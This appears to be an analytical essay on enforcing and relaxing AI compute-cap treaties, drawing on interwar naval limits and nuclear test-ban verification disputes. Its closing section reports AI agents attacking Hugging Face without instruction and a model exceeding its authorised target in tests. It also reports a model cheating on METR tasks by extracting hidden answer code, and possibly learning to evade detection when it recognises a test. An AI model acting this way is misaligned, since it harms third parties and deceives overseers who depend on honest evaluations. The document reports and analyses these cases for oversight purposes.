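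The estimates also measure different things. Some cover only the first stage of training, while MIRI's includes post-training and follows the most efficient models at each date. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) instead estimates the progress shared by 809 models. It found a 7.5-fold gain between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year. But in the same data, the least compute that any major developer used to reach a modest test score fell 50-fold, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Negotiators setting a cap have to worry more about the most efficient developer than the average one.

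Some of the largest gains come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. Researchers usually leave out the compute that went into the larger model, so the small one looks extremely efficient. Distillation would still help developers under the MIRI draft, because the large models of 2025 would remain in use and could serve as teachers. But it mostly helps a small model catch up with its teacher, so it is a weaker threat to a cap meant to stop models from surpassing today's best.

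### Why a treaty might slow progress

All these estimates cover years when developers were also increasing their compute. A treaty would stop that growth, which might lower g. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most of the inventions saved little compute, less than tenfold in total. The big exception was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its compute savings over the older LSTM design grew with scale, from a factor of 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP to a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

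Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in larger runs. If that whole share had come from growing compute, a cap would reduce a g of 3 to 3⁰·¹², or about 1.14, and three years of progress would multiply the value of a capped run by only 1.5. This is an extreme case, because researchers still had to invent the Transformer, and it already saved a lot of compute at the scales used in 2017.

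The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the proposed cap, and the results for larger runs are extrapolations. They also provide little evidence about the effects of better training data. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely explanation. A cap on compute would not stop developers from improving their data.

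AI systems that do AI research could also keep g high. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled a laboratory with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of chips, where better AI speeds up the search for still better AI. Progress accelerated without limit in 49 percent of the simulations. The result depended most on how fast efficiency improves, which nobody can measure well. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which a treaty cap would worsen, so 49 percent is probably too high for a world with a cap.

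### How the draft tries to restrict research

Scher and colleagues do not count on progress slowing by itself, so Article VIII of their draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on better AI chips and on methods for spreading a training run over many small sites. A central office would classify such research as either "controlled", which it would monitor, or "prohibited". Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

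Scher and colleagues argue that a cap on compute alone would leave open the other route to better AI, more efficient methods. They cite an estimate that a single invention, the Transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. They would therefore restrict research into such methods too, though they admit that restrictions like this are normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work, and governments would protect whistleblowers. Developers could use only approved methods in any run above 10²² FLOP, so an unfamiliar method in a monitored run would be evidence that someone had broken the rules.

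The restrictions would be hard to enforce because researchers can test many ideas far below the monitoring threshold. Gundlach and colleagues did all their training with less than a ten-thousandth of 10²² FLOP. Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting the research later, because many methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and a laboratory would need a bigger run to be sure its idea worked. Barnett adds that researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might not open their classified programmes to foreigners. If AI systems could do the research themselves, interviews with people would reveal much less.

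### Gains made after training

A cap on training does not limit what users do with a finished model, such as writing better instructions for it, connecting it to other software, or letting it work longer on each problem. The MIRI draft limits methods that change a model's parameters and explicitly excludes those that do not, such as prompting.

In estimates collected by Epoch AI, individual improvements made after the main training had the same effect as 5 to 30 times more training compute. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, gained about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. Reasoning models need extra training, so the draft's cap of 10²³ FLOP would restrict some of this progress. But once a model has learned to reason, its owner can make it more capable by using more compute for each answer, and that compute does not count towards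 the training limit.

If longer answers improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained with 10²⁵. The parties could respond by monitoring how people run models on AI chips as well as how they train them. Barnett considers this much harder, because a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. The largest gains from longer answers may still require big clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

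### The pressure to raise a threshold

A fixed compute threshold permits more capable models as algorithms improve, but companies usually complain that it has become too strict. This is because their training runs also grow. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, a developer whose biggest run used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP one year would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ the next. As this growth continues, the threshold comes to cover ordinary commercial products that are far from the most advanced.

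The EU had reached this point by April 2026. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the European Commission had not committed to one. A review was among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarised press coverage of an internal note. An update could lower the threshold, but concern that too many models will pass it suggests an increase.

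There is a good case for raising a threshold that covers too many models. A regulator with a fixed staff can examine five models closely, but not fifty. Years of ordinary use may also show that models of a certain size are safe enough. The MIRI draft would ban new training at the scale of DeepSeek-R1 (roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (roughly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP), although anyone can already download both. A company could reasonably ask what the world gains by forbidding it to train an equivalent. Compute is also only a rough guide to capability. Mertens and colleagues found that compute efficiency can differ more than 40-fold between two models from the same company, so a weak model can exceed a threshold that a stronger one stays under.

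Whether a compute limit should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If a law is meant to pick out the few most advanced models for closer study, its threshold has to rise as those models grow, while a treaty cap meant to keep every model below a certain level of danger has to fall as methods improve. Governments could easily confuse the two, since both are measured in FLOP. Suppose training methods became three times as efficient each year, and after three years the parties to a treaty raised its cap tenfold. The largest legal training run would then be equivalent to one using 270 times the original cap with the methods available at signing.

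According to Finke, the normal way to relax an AI treaty is to raise the cap in several steps as the risks come under control. This makes sense if the parties first work out how far technical advances have already loosened the cap.

### The naval treaties

Navies had a similar problem between the world wars. In February 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers and the size of each ship. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Cruisers could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit how many each country could build.

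The negotiators expected technology to change. Article XXI called for a conference after eight years to consider "possible technical and scientific developments". Two later treaties and a protocol revised the limits:

| Agreement | Maximum battleship | Maximum gun | Limits on total tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | 35,000 tons | 16 inches | Battleships and carriers |
| London, 1930 | 35,000 tons | 16 inches | Cruisers, destroyers and submarines added |
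| London, 1936 | 35,000 tons | 14 inches, or 16 if Japan or Italy refused | None |
| Protocol, 1938 | 45,000 tons | 16 inches | None |

Naval architects soon found ways to build more powerful warships within tonnage limits. Britain placed all nine 16-inch guns of HMS *Nelson*, completed in 1927, in front of the bridge, so that a shorter belt of heavy armour could protect them. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to ships of 10,000 tons, but Germany saved weight with welded hulls and diesel engines and put 11-inch guns on ships hardly larger than cruisers.

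The 1930 London Naval Treaty classed cruisers as heavy if their guns were larger than 6.1 inches. Japan had little room left for heavy cruisers, so it built the *Mogami* class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns in mountings designed for later replacement, and fitted 8-inch guns after it left the treaties. The same treaty exempted surface ships of up to 600 tons, and Japan built torpedo boats just under that size with the weapons of a larger vessel. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, was so top-heavy that it capsized in a storm in March 1934, and about 100 men died. The need to keep a ship stable limited how much weaponry designers could fit per ton, but there is no known comparable limit on how much AI capability developers can get per FLOP.

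Some governments also lied about the weight of their ships. The treaties counted "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel, and relied on each government to report it. Italy declared its battleship *Littorio* at the 35,000-ton limit, but it displaced more than 40,000. Germany, which had accepted the same limit in its agreements with Britain, also declared 35,000 tons for the *Bismarck*, which displaced about 41,000. Britain had no right to inspect foreign ships, but in 1936 an explosion forced the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* into the British dockyard at Gibraltar, where the British could see that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit for cruisers.

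### The escalator clause of 1938

The Washington treaty expired at the end of 1936 because Japan had given notice in 1934 that it was withdrawing. Only Britain, the United States and France signed the new London treaty in March 1936, and they wanted protection against countries outside it. Their model was the 1930 treaty's "escalator clause", which let a party exceed its tonnage limit if a non-member's shipbuilding threatened its security. Britain used the 1930 clause in 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

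Article 25 of the 1936 treaty applied the same idea to the size of ships and guns. If a country outside the treaty "authorised, constructed or acquired" a warship above the limits, each party could exceed those limits as far as it thought its security required. A party doing so had to notify the others, explain why and consult them for three months to keep the increase as small as possible.

By early 1938 there were persistent reports that Japan was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. On 5 February the three governments asked Japan to promise that it would not exceed the limits, and said that without this promise they would have to assume it was exceeding them. Japan refused a week later, replying that its silence proved nothing and that it saw no use in exchanging information without fair limits on the total size of fleets. The three governments invoked Article 25 at the end of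 March and raised the limit to 45,000 tons on 30 June.

Japan's reply had some logic. It had rejected limits on the size of ships for years unless the other powers allowed it an equal fleet, so it would probably have refused even with nothing to hide. Suppose a British official initially put the chance of oversized ships at 50 percent. If Japan was certain to refuse if it was building them and 70 percent likely to refuse if it was not, the refusal should have raised his estimate to only 59 percent. Article 25 referred to a ship that a country had authorised or built, and the three governments had no proof of one.

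But they were right. Japan had laid the keel of the *Yamato* in November 1937 and that of its sister ship *Musashi* on 29 March 1938, two days before the three governments invoked the clause. Each displaced about 64,000 tons and carried nine 18.1-inch guns, so even a ship built to the new limit would have been far too small to match them. Japan hid the ships behind screens and officially described the guns as 16-inch. The other powers did not learn their full size until much later.

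The increase was also defensible given what the three governments knew at the time. A battleship took about four years to build, so waiting for proof would have put them years behind. No country had to build up to the higher limit. Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being, and France at 35,000 as long as no other continental European power went higher. Only the United States planned ships of the full size, which became the *Iowa* class. The decision cannot have provoked Japan into building its ships, because their design was already complete. Its main drawback was that it loosened the last common limit on battleships for everyone, based on evidence that would have looked the same if Japan had been bluffing.

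An escalator clause in an AI treaty would be riskier than the one in the naval treaty. The United States did not lay down the first *Iowa*-class battleship until 1940, so the parties had time to lower the limit again if the reports about Japan turned out to be false. A developer with enough chips could train a model up to a higher compute cap within months, and that model would still exist if the parties later discovered that they had raised the cap by mistake.

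## Disputed measurements in the nuclear test bans

Japan could hide the size of the battleship *Yamato* behind screens, but other countries can record the waves that a nuclear explosion sends through the ground. Since 1958, governments' arguments about test bans have therefore been largely about measurements. Later tests and published records have settled several of these disputes, showing who was right and sometimes whether those who were wrong had reason to know better.

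### The control posts and the big hole

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a test ban in 1958, when radioactive fallout from tests in the atmosphere was alarming the public. Other countries could detect those tests by collecting the debris, but underground tests were harder to monitor because a small one can look like an earthquake on a seismometer. That summer, experts from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva and agreed that a network of about 170 stations on land and 10 ships could identify most underground explosions of 5 kilotons or more. They also agreed that inspectors should visit the sites of unexplained events. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.

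The experts relied mainly on the direction of the ground's first movement to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. A station can detect the difference only if the first movement stands out from the background noise. The experts' data on first movements came from a single fully contained nuclear test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion in Nevada in 1957.

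In October 1958 the United States set off several more bombs underground in Nevada, and the seismic signals were weaker than the experts had assumed. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so the network would have to distinguish explosions of a given size from many more earthquakes. American scientists now estimated that it would work only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. The United States presented the new data in January 1959, but the Soviet delegation refused for months to discuss them, treating them as a pretext for demanding more inspections.

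The measurements were genuine, but Nevada was unrepresentative. The hot rock deep beneath it absorbs seismic waves, so an explosion there looks smaller from far away than the same explosion in most other regions. The Pentagon funded a large research programme in response, and some of its findings restored confidence in detecting tests. A 3-kiloton test in New Mexico in December 1961 sent much stronger waves to the east than to the west. By 1962 American scientists had also concluded that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions than they had thought. The United States cut its demand from as many as 20 inspections a year to 7, but the Soviet Union offered only 3.

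In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a country could muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, a method now called decoupling. Better seismometers could not fully solve this problem. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and cracks the rock around it and produces a strong seismic wave. In a big enough cavity, the hot gas spreads over so much wall that the rock only flexes and springs back. According to Latter's theory, this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to about 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion could look like one of 1 kiloton. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a test ban, checked the theory, found it sound and had to present it to the Soviet scientists in Geneva.

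The cavity's volume has to grow in proportion to the yield, because the same pressure on the walls requires the same energy per cubic metre. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) gives a radius of about 20 metres for 1 kiloton, or a volume of about 33,500 cubic metres. Hiding 300 kilotons would take about 10 million cubic metres, roughly four times the volume of the Great Pyramid, and the excavators would also have to hide the rock or salt they removed. Latter was therefore right about the physics, but the most alarming examples were impractical. In 1966 the United States tested the idea with a 380-ton nuclear explosion in a Mississippi salt dome, inside a cavity left by an earlier test. The signal fell by a factor of about 70, far less than a factor of 300 but enough to make small tests hard to find.

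Opponents of a ban also argued that more testing would lead to cleaner weapons. In June 1957 Edward Teller and two colleagues told President Eisenhower that their laboratory could develop "clean" hydrogen bombs with almost no fallout. Two days later Eisenhower told reporters that the scientists needed four or five more years to produce an absolutely clean bomb. They never produced one, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission explosion to set it off and the neutrons from fusion make nearby material radioactive. But designers did make much cleaner bombs, and one American test in 1956 had already drawn about 95 percent of its energy from fusion.

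Teller also wanted to use nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals. In July 1962 a 104-kiloton test in Nevada dug a crater nearly 400 metres wide and spread fallout over several states. The United States never used the method commercially. The idea had some practical value, since the Soviet Union carried out more than 100 explosions for civilian purposes, such as sealing burning gas wells. But few of the uses lasted even there.

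The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where detection was not in serious dispute. It left underground tests legal as long as no debris crossed a border. American negotiators dropped their request for an exception for peaceful explosions when the Soviet side accepted a withdrawal clause. The argument over inspections helps explain why the treaty stopped short of a full ban, but the American Joint Chiefs of Staff also made their support conditional on a vigorous programme of underground tests. The two countries later conducted more than 1,000 underground tests. Their armed forces would have had reasons to keep testing even if both sides had agreed on the seismology.

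### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons from March 1976. The US Senate did not approve it, but both governments said they would respect the limit. American analysts used distant seismometers to estimate the yields of Soviet tests, and many of the estimates were well above 150 kilotons. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the evidence was ambiguous but a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". In a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, Michael Krepon recalled that the treaty was stuck in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating.

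Seismologists relate the magnitude of an explosion, m, to its yield in kilotons, Y, by the formula

m = a + b log Y

where the logarithm is to base 10, and a and b depend on the rock at the site and along the path of the waves. Published values for the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, are about 4.45 for a and 0.75 for b. For Nevada they are about 3.92 and 0.81. The Soviet site lies on old, cold rock that transmits seismic waves well, so the same bomb produces a higher magnitude there.

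The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so a Soviet test exactly at the limit has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. An analyst who converts this back with the Nevada values gets

log Y = (6.08 − 3.92)/0.81 = 2.67

which is about 470 kilotons. A legal test therefore looks like one more than three times the limit. On the Nevada scale, a Soviet bomb of only 44 kilotons would already read as 150. The gap between the two sites at this yield is 0.4 magnitude units, and an analyst who corrected for only half of it would still put the legal test at about 260 kilotons.

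Random error could make a single estimate from distant stations wrong by a factor of two, even with the right values of a and b. If the Soviet Union had tested repeatedly at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about half of the estimates would have exceeded it. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the spread of estimates for Soviet tests was about what one would expect from a country that was complying.

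Using Nevada as the standard was at first an honest mistake. The United States knew the exact yields of its own tests, most of which it had conducted there, and the Soviet Union did not publish its yields. But in 1982 the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden explained the difference between the sites in *Scientific American* and argued that the Soviet Union had kept to the limit. American intelligence agencies also revised their method during the 1980s, which lowered their estimates of Soviet yields. Administration officials could still say honestly that the estimates were uncertain, but by 1984 they had good reason to doubt that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

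The treaty's protocol required each side to hand over geological data and the yields of past tests for calibration, but only after ratification. These data could have given the Senate the confidence in the measurements that it wanted before ratifying.

Private scientists were the first to get around this arrangement. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the Semipalatinsk test site. The Americans had to switch them off during Soviet tests, but recordings of earthquakes and chemical explosions showed how well the local rock carried seismic waves.

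The two governments then measured one of each other's bombs in the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, with American scientists going to Semipalatinsk and Soviet scientists to Nevada. The American team lowered a cable into a hole beside the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable from the bottom up, and electronics at the surface recorded how fast the cable shortened. A bigger explosion drives a faster shock, so the team could calculate the yield from the speed without knowing how seismic waves travel across a continent. Sykes and Göran Ekström used distant seismic recordings to estimate the Soviet bomb's yield at around 115 kilotons, close to the on-site results reported in the press.

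In June 1990 the two countries signed a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons, and the Senate approved the treaty that September by 98 votes to 0. Soviet scientists had also published the yields of many older tests, and these fitted the corrected scale. Independent seismologists had reached roughly the right answer from distant recordings years before, but it took an explosion of known size at the disputed site to convince the officials who had doubts. The politics had also changed, since Mikhail Gorbachev had let foreigners into places his predecessors had kept closed.

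### What "zero yield" means

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans every nuclear explosion but does not define "explosion". Early in the talks, the nuclear powers wanted to exempt very small tests. The United States reportedly proposed a ceiling of about 2 kilograms of TNT, Russia 10 tons, and France more than 100 tons. In August 1995 President Clinton proposed a limit of zero, which the others eventually accepted.

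A zero-yield test ban still allows experiments that release some nuclear energy. In a chain reaction, each splitting atom causes on average k others to split. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and one initial fission leads to 1/(1 − k) fissions in total, or 10 if k is 0.9. If k is 1.1, the number of fissions grows by 10% each generation, so one fission becomes more than 13,000 after 100 generations, which take about a microsecond in a weapon. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the negotiating states all understood the ban to cover any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, meaning one with k above 1. Subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium but k stays below 1, remain legal.

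Outsiders can hardly tell whether a test has crossed this line. Hydronuclear tests fall just above it. In these tests, the chain reaction starts to grow but may release less energy than a kilogram of TNT. Distant seismometers cannot detect them, and the preparations look much like those for a legal experiment. Some American critics of the treaty suspect that Russia and China secretly read it as allowing hydronuclear tests, though Russian diplomats have said publicly that it bans them.

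In May 2019 Robert Ashley, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was "probably" not observing the zero-yield standard. When his audience questioned him, he spoke of Russia's capability to conduct tests that would violate it. Two weeks later the agency stated more firmly that Russia had conducted tests with a nuclear yield. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, repeated the charge in February 2026 and described the Russian tests as "supercritical". Russia denies the charge, and the United States has not published any measurements to support it, just as it has not published its flight data for the 9M729 missile.

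Stations outside Russia cannot settle a charge that it conducted a hydronuclear test, but a visit might. A growing chain reaction gives off far more neutrons and gamma rays than a subcritical one, so inspectors could use detectors beside the test vessel to distinguish the two without learning the design inside. Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, said in 2023 that the United States was open to exchanging such visits. Neither Russia nor China has announced an exchange. For now, a government with secret intelligence may be right about a hydronuclear test, but others cannot check its claim.

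### The event of 22 June 2020

In his speech, DiNanno also accused China of a larger test. DiNanno (2026) stated in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, prepared for tests in the hundreds of tons, and used decoupling to hide them. He gave one date, 22 June 2020. According to Liang, the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the charge groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

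The CTBTO, the organisation set up to monitor the CTBT, runs a network of 307 certified facilities, out of a planned 337. Its head responded the same day in Floyd (2026), *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, saying that the network had detected nothing on that date consistent with a nuclear test. He said it could detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, a tenth of the threshold the experts of 1958 had hoped for.

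On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the test took place at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and had a magnitude of about 2.75. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identifies the station as PS23 in Kazakhstan, part of the CTBTO's network and about 720 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site. A second statement by Floyd (2026) confirmed two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. He said they were far below 500 tons and that these data alone could not show their cause. The coordinates he gave for them are about 60 kilometres apart, although such weak signals are hard to locate.

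The new statement added to the first without contradicting it, since a network can record a tremor without being able to identify its cause. For comparison, Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for China's known tests between 1990 and 1996. Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold difference in ground motion, so the smallest of those tests shook the ground about 140 times as strongly as the 2020 event.

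The yield formula shows that the magnitude proves little. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences that gives a decoupling factor of up to 70 in salt and 20 to 40 in other rock. China's known tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, not salt. The following table converts a magnitude of 2.75 into a yield using the values for each of the two older test sites.

| Values used | No cavity | Cavity in hard rock | Cavity in salt |
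|---|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk | 5 tons | 110–220 tons | 380 tons |
| Nevada | 36 tons | 720–1,400 tons | 2,500 tons |

Neither row is reliable, because both sets of values come from much larger explosions and neither describes Lop Nur. The first row fits the American allegation of a muffled test with a yield of hundreds of tons, but it also fits 5 tons of ordinary explosive at a mine. The calculation can show only that the allegation is possible, because using the decoupling factor means assuming that China used a cavity, which is part of what the United States has to prove.

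The shape of the signal is better evidence. An explosion mainly produces compressional waves, which push and pull the ground along their path, while an earthquake usually produces stronger shear waves, which shake it sideways. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found strong compressional waves in the signal, which an explosion could explain. But it warned that natural earthquakes can look similar when only one station has good data. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR that he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence" and could neither confirm nor deny a test (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

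Kitov reprocessed the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June 2020 with a more sensitive method, which searches for signals that resemble those of earlier events. His program found 30 possible events in the region, 12 of them on the 22nd, while the official bulletin listed only one. That event, which had a magnitude of 3.87, came more than an hour after the alleged test, and Kitov considers it too strong to be a hidden test. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00, which suggested to him that most came from mines and other industry. The alleged test also falls within those hours. No analyst has reviewed his list, but it shows that faint tremors are common around Lop Nur.

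CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in satellite images for or against the allegation. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), no other government or intelligence service had confirmed it by 17 February. American agencies may have evidence from intercepted messages or human sources that they cannot reveal, and China has been drilling and building at Lop Nur in recent years. But the public evidence supports only a small, unexplained event that may have been an explosion.

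If China did carry out the test, the test's value would have depended on the size of the explosion. The 2012 report found that tests below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons. Between 100 tons and 1 kiloton, a country could improve some designs for the part of the bomb that compresses the nuclear material. The report also warned that a cheater could not be sure how well a cavity would muffle the blast. Kitov adds that radioactive gas can escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal a test that no seismometer detected.

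The CTBT would allow on-site inspections, but only once it is in force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. The same problem arose in 1974, with fewer governments involved. The Korea Times's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Egypt, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea as the nine whose ratification is still needed. Russia had ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023. The United States and China could instead agree on a visit between themselves, as Washington and Moscow did in 1988. The short-lived gases that inspectors usually look for would be gone after six years, but drilling into the right cavity could still recover radioactive debris.

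Meanwhile, the United States is trying to improve detection from a distance. On 30 September 2026 it set off a large chemical explosion in a tunnel in Nevada and recorded it with seismometers, air-pressure sensors and gas samplers. NNSA (2026) said the aim was to get better at detecting decoupled explosions. Matthew Napoli, a senior official of the agency, said it had prepared a very large cavity about 300 metres underground for this purpose, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. The data should reduce uncertainty about decoupled explosions in that kind of rock. Applying them to Lop Nur would again mean using measurements from one country's site to interpret signals from another's.

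### American policy on testing

The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosion since 1992. On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests warheads, and that some listeners thought Trump meant missiles. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. But DiNanno said in his speech that "equal basis" referred to Russian and Chinese tests with a nuclear yield. He did not say what the United States would do in return. If it conducted the kind of tests it accuses Russia of, they might be too small for anyone to detect. Türkiye Gazetesi reported after the Nevada experiment that Washington had still not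 made clear whether explosive tests would resume.

Supporters of testing used to argue that old warheads might stop working. They had reason to worry, especially about plutonium, which damages itself as it decays. Laboratory studies resolved this concern without nuclear test explosions. In 2006 the JASON group, a panel of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the studies and found that the plutonium cores of most American warhead types should last at least 100 years, about twice as long as earlier estimates.

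A newer argument concerns electronics. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, said at a conference on 18 November 2026 that nobody knows how well modern phones, power grids and weapons would survive a nuclear blast. Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (2026) reports him saying that the computer models date from a time when transistors were thousands of times larger. The danger is real, since an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific in 1962 damaged street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

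But Luckey's history is partly wrong, which weakens his case. He recalled rows of pickup trucks and washing machines in almost every test from the 1960s to the early 1990s. Trials with cars and household goods date mainly from the 1950s, and all American tests after 1963 were underground, though some exposed military equipment to radiation in tunnels. Luckey described an attack with a bomb in space. An underground test cannot reproduce the widespread electromagnetic pulse from such a bomb, and a test in space would violate the 1963 treaty, which the United States has ratified. Engineers can produce similar pulses and radiation with machines on the ground. These machines may miss effects that only a real bomb would reveal, so the gap in knowledge may exist, but an underground test would fill little of it.

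Other countries would probably respond to an American test with their own. Floyd told Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, that one country's return to testing could set off a "domino effect". Russia has said it would test if the United States did. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) quotes experts who expected other nations to use the opportunity to catch up. The United States has conducted more than 1,000 tests and China 45, so Chinese designers would probably learn more from a new round than American designers would.

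## Disputed claims about what AI systems can do

American and Soviet scientists settled their argument over nuclear test yields by exploding a bomb of known size at the disputed site, but AI evaluators have no comparable reference. A model's score depends on the tasks, the software that connects the model to them and what counts as success, so a government that wants a limit relaxed can often find a result that supports its case.

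Companies and officials already make four kinds of claim that a government could use to demand the relaxation of an AI treaty.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Our system is now safe | Tests by outsiders, incident records from ordinary use, and signs that the model behaves the same when it does not suspect a test | The developer |
| The rival is about to overtake us | The rival's unreleased models, chip stocks and spending | The rival and, in part, foreign intelligence services |
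| The limit no longer stops the danger | Dangerous models built within the limit or by countries outside it | Developers and those governments |
| Compliance cannot be checked | Trials in which inspectors miss planted violations | Inspectors and the companies they inspect |

Each of these claims can also support a stricter limit. For example, when algorithmic progress makes a compute threshold less effective, the parties could lower the threshold. The side that wants to relax a limit usually holds the evidence, except when the claim is about a rival's progress.

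### Claims that a system is safe

OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, its most aligned model, meaning the one that best does what its users intend. Two months before the release, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a hard or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that Astra never went beyond the target, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards.

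A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, but a model that never breaks the rules in a test could still break them in use. If it breaks them in none of 300 independent trials, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its true rate is about 1 percent. At that rate, it would break them in about 1,000 of 100,000 runs.

The model may also have recognised the test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Sol in June and saw it reason about how evaluators were testing it. Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Astra's perfect score could mean that it behaves better or that it has learned to avoid detection. METR thought that evaluators could not distinguish these explanations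 through tests before release and would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 5 in July relied partly on a comparison with an earlier model, Fable 5. Anthropic had judged that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and it found Opus 5 no more capable overall, with no new worrying properties. This is a sensible way to save work, but an error in the first assessment would carry over to the assessment of every model that Anthropic compares with Fable 5.

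### One model, several scores

METR had tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 40. Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

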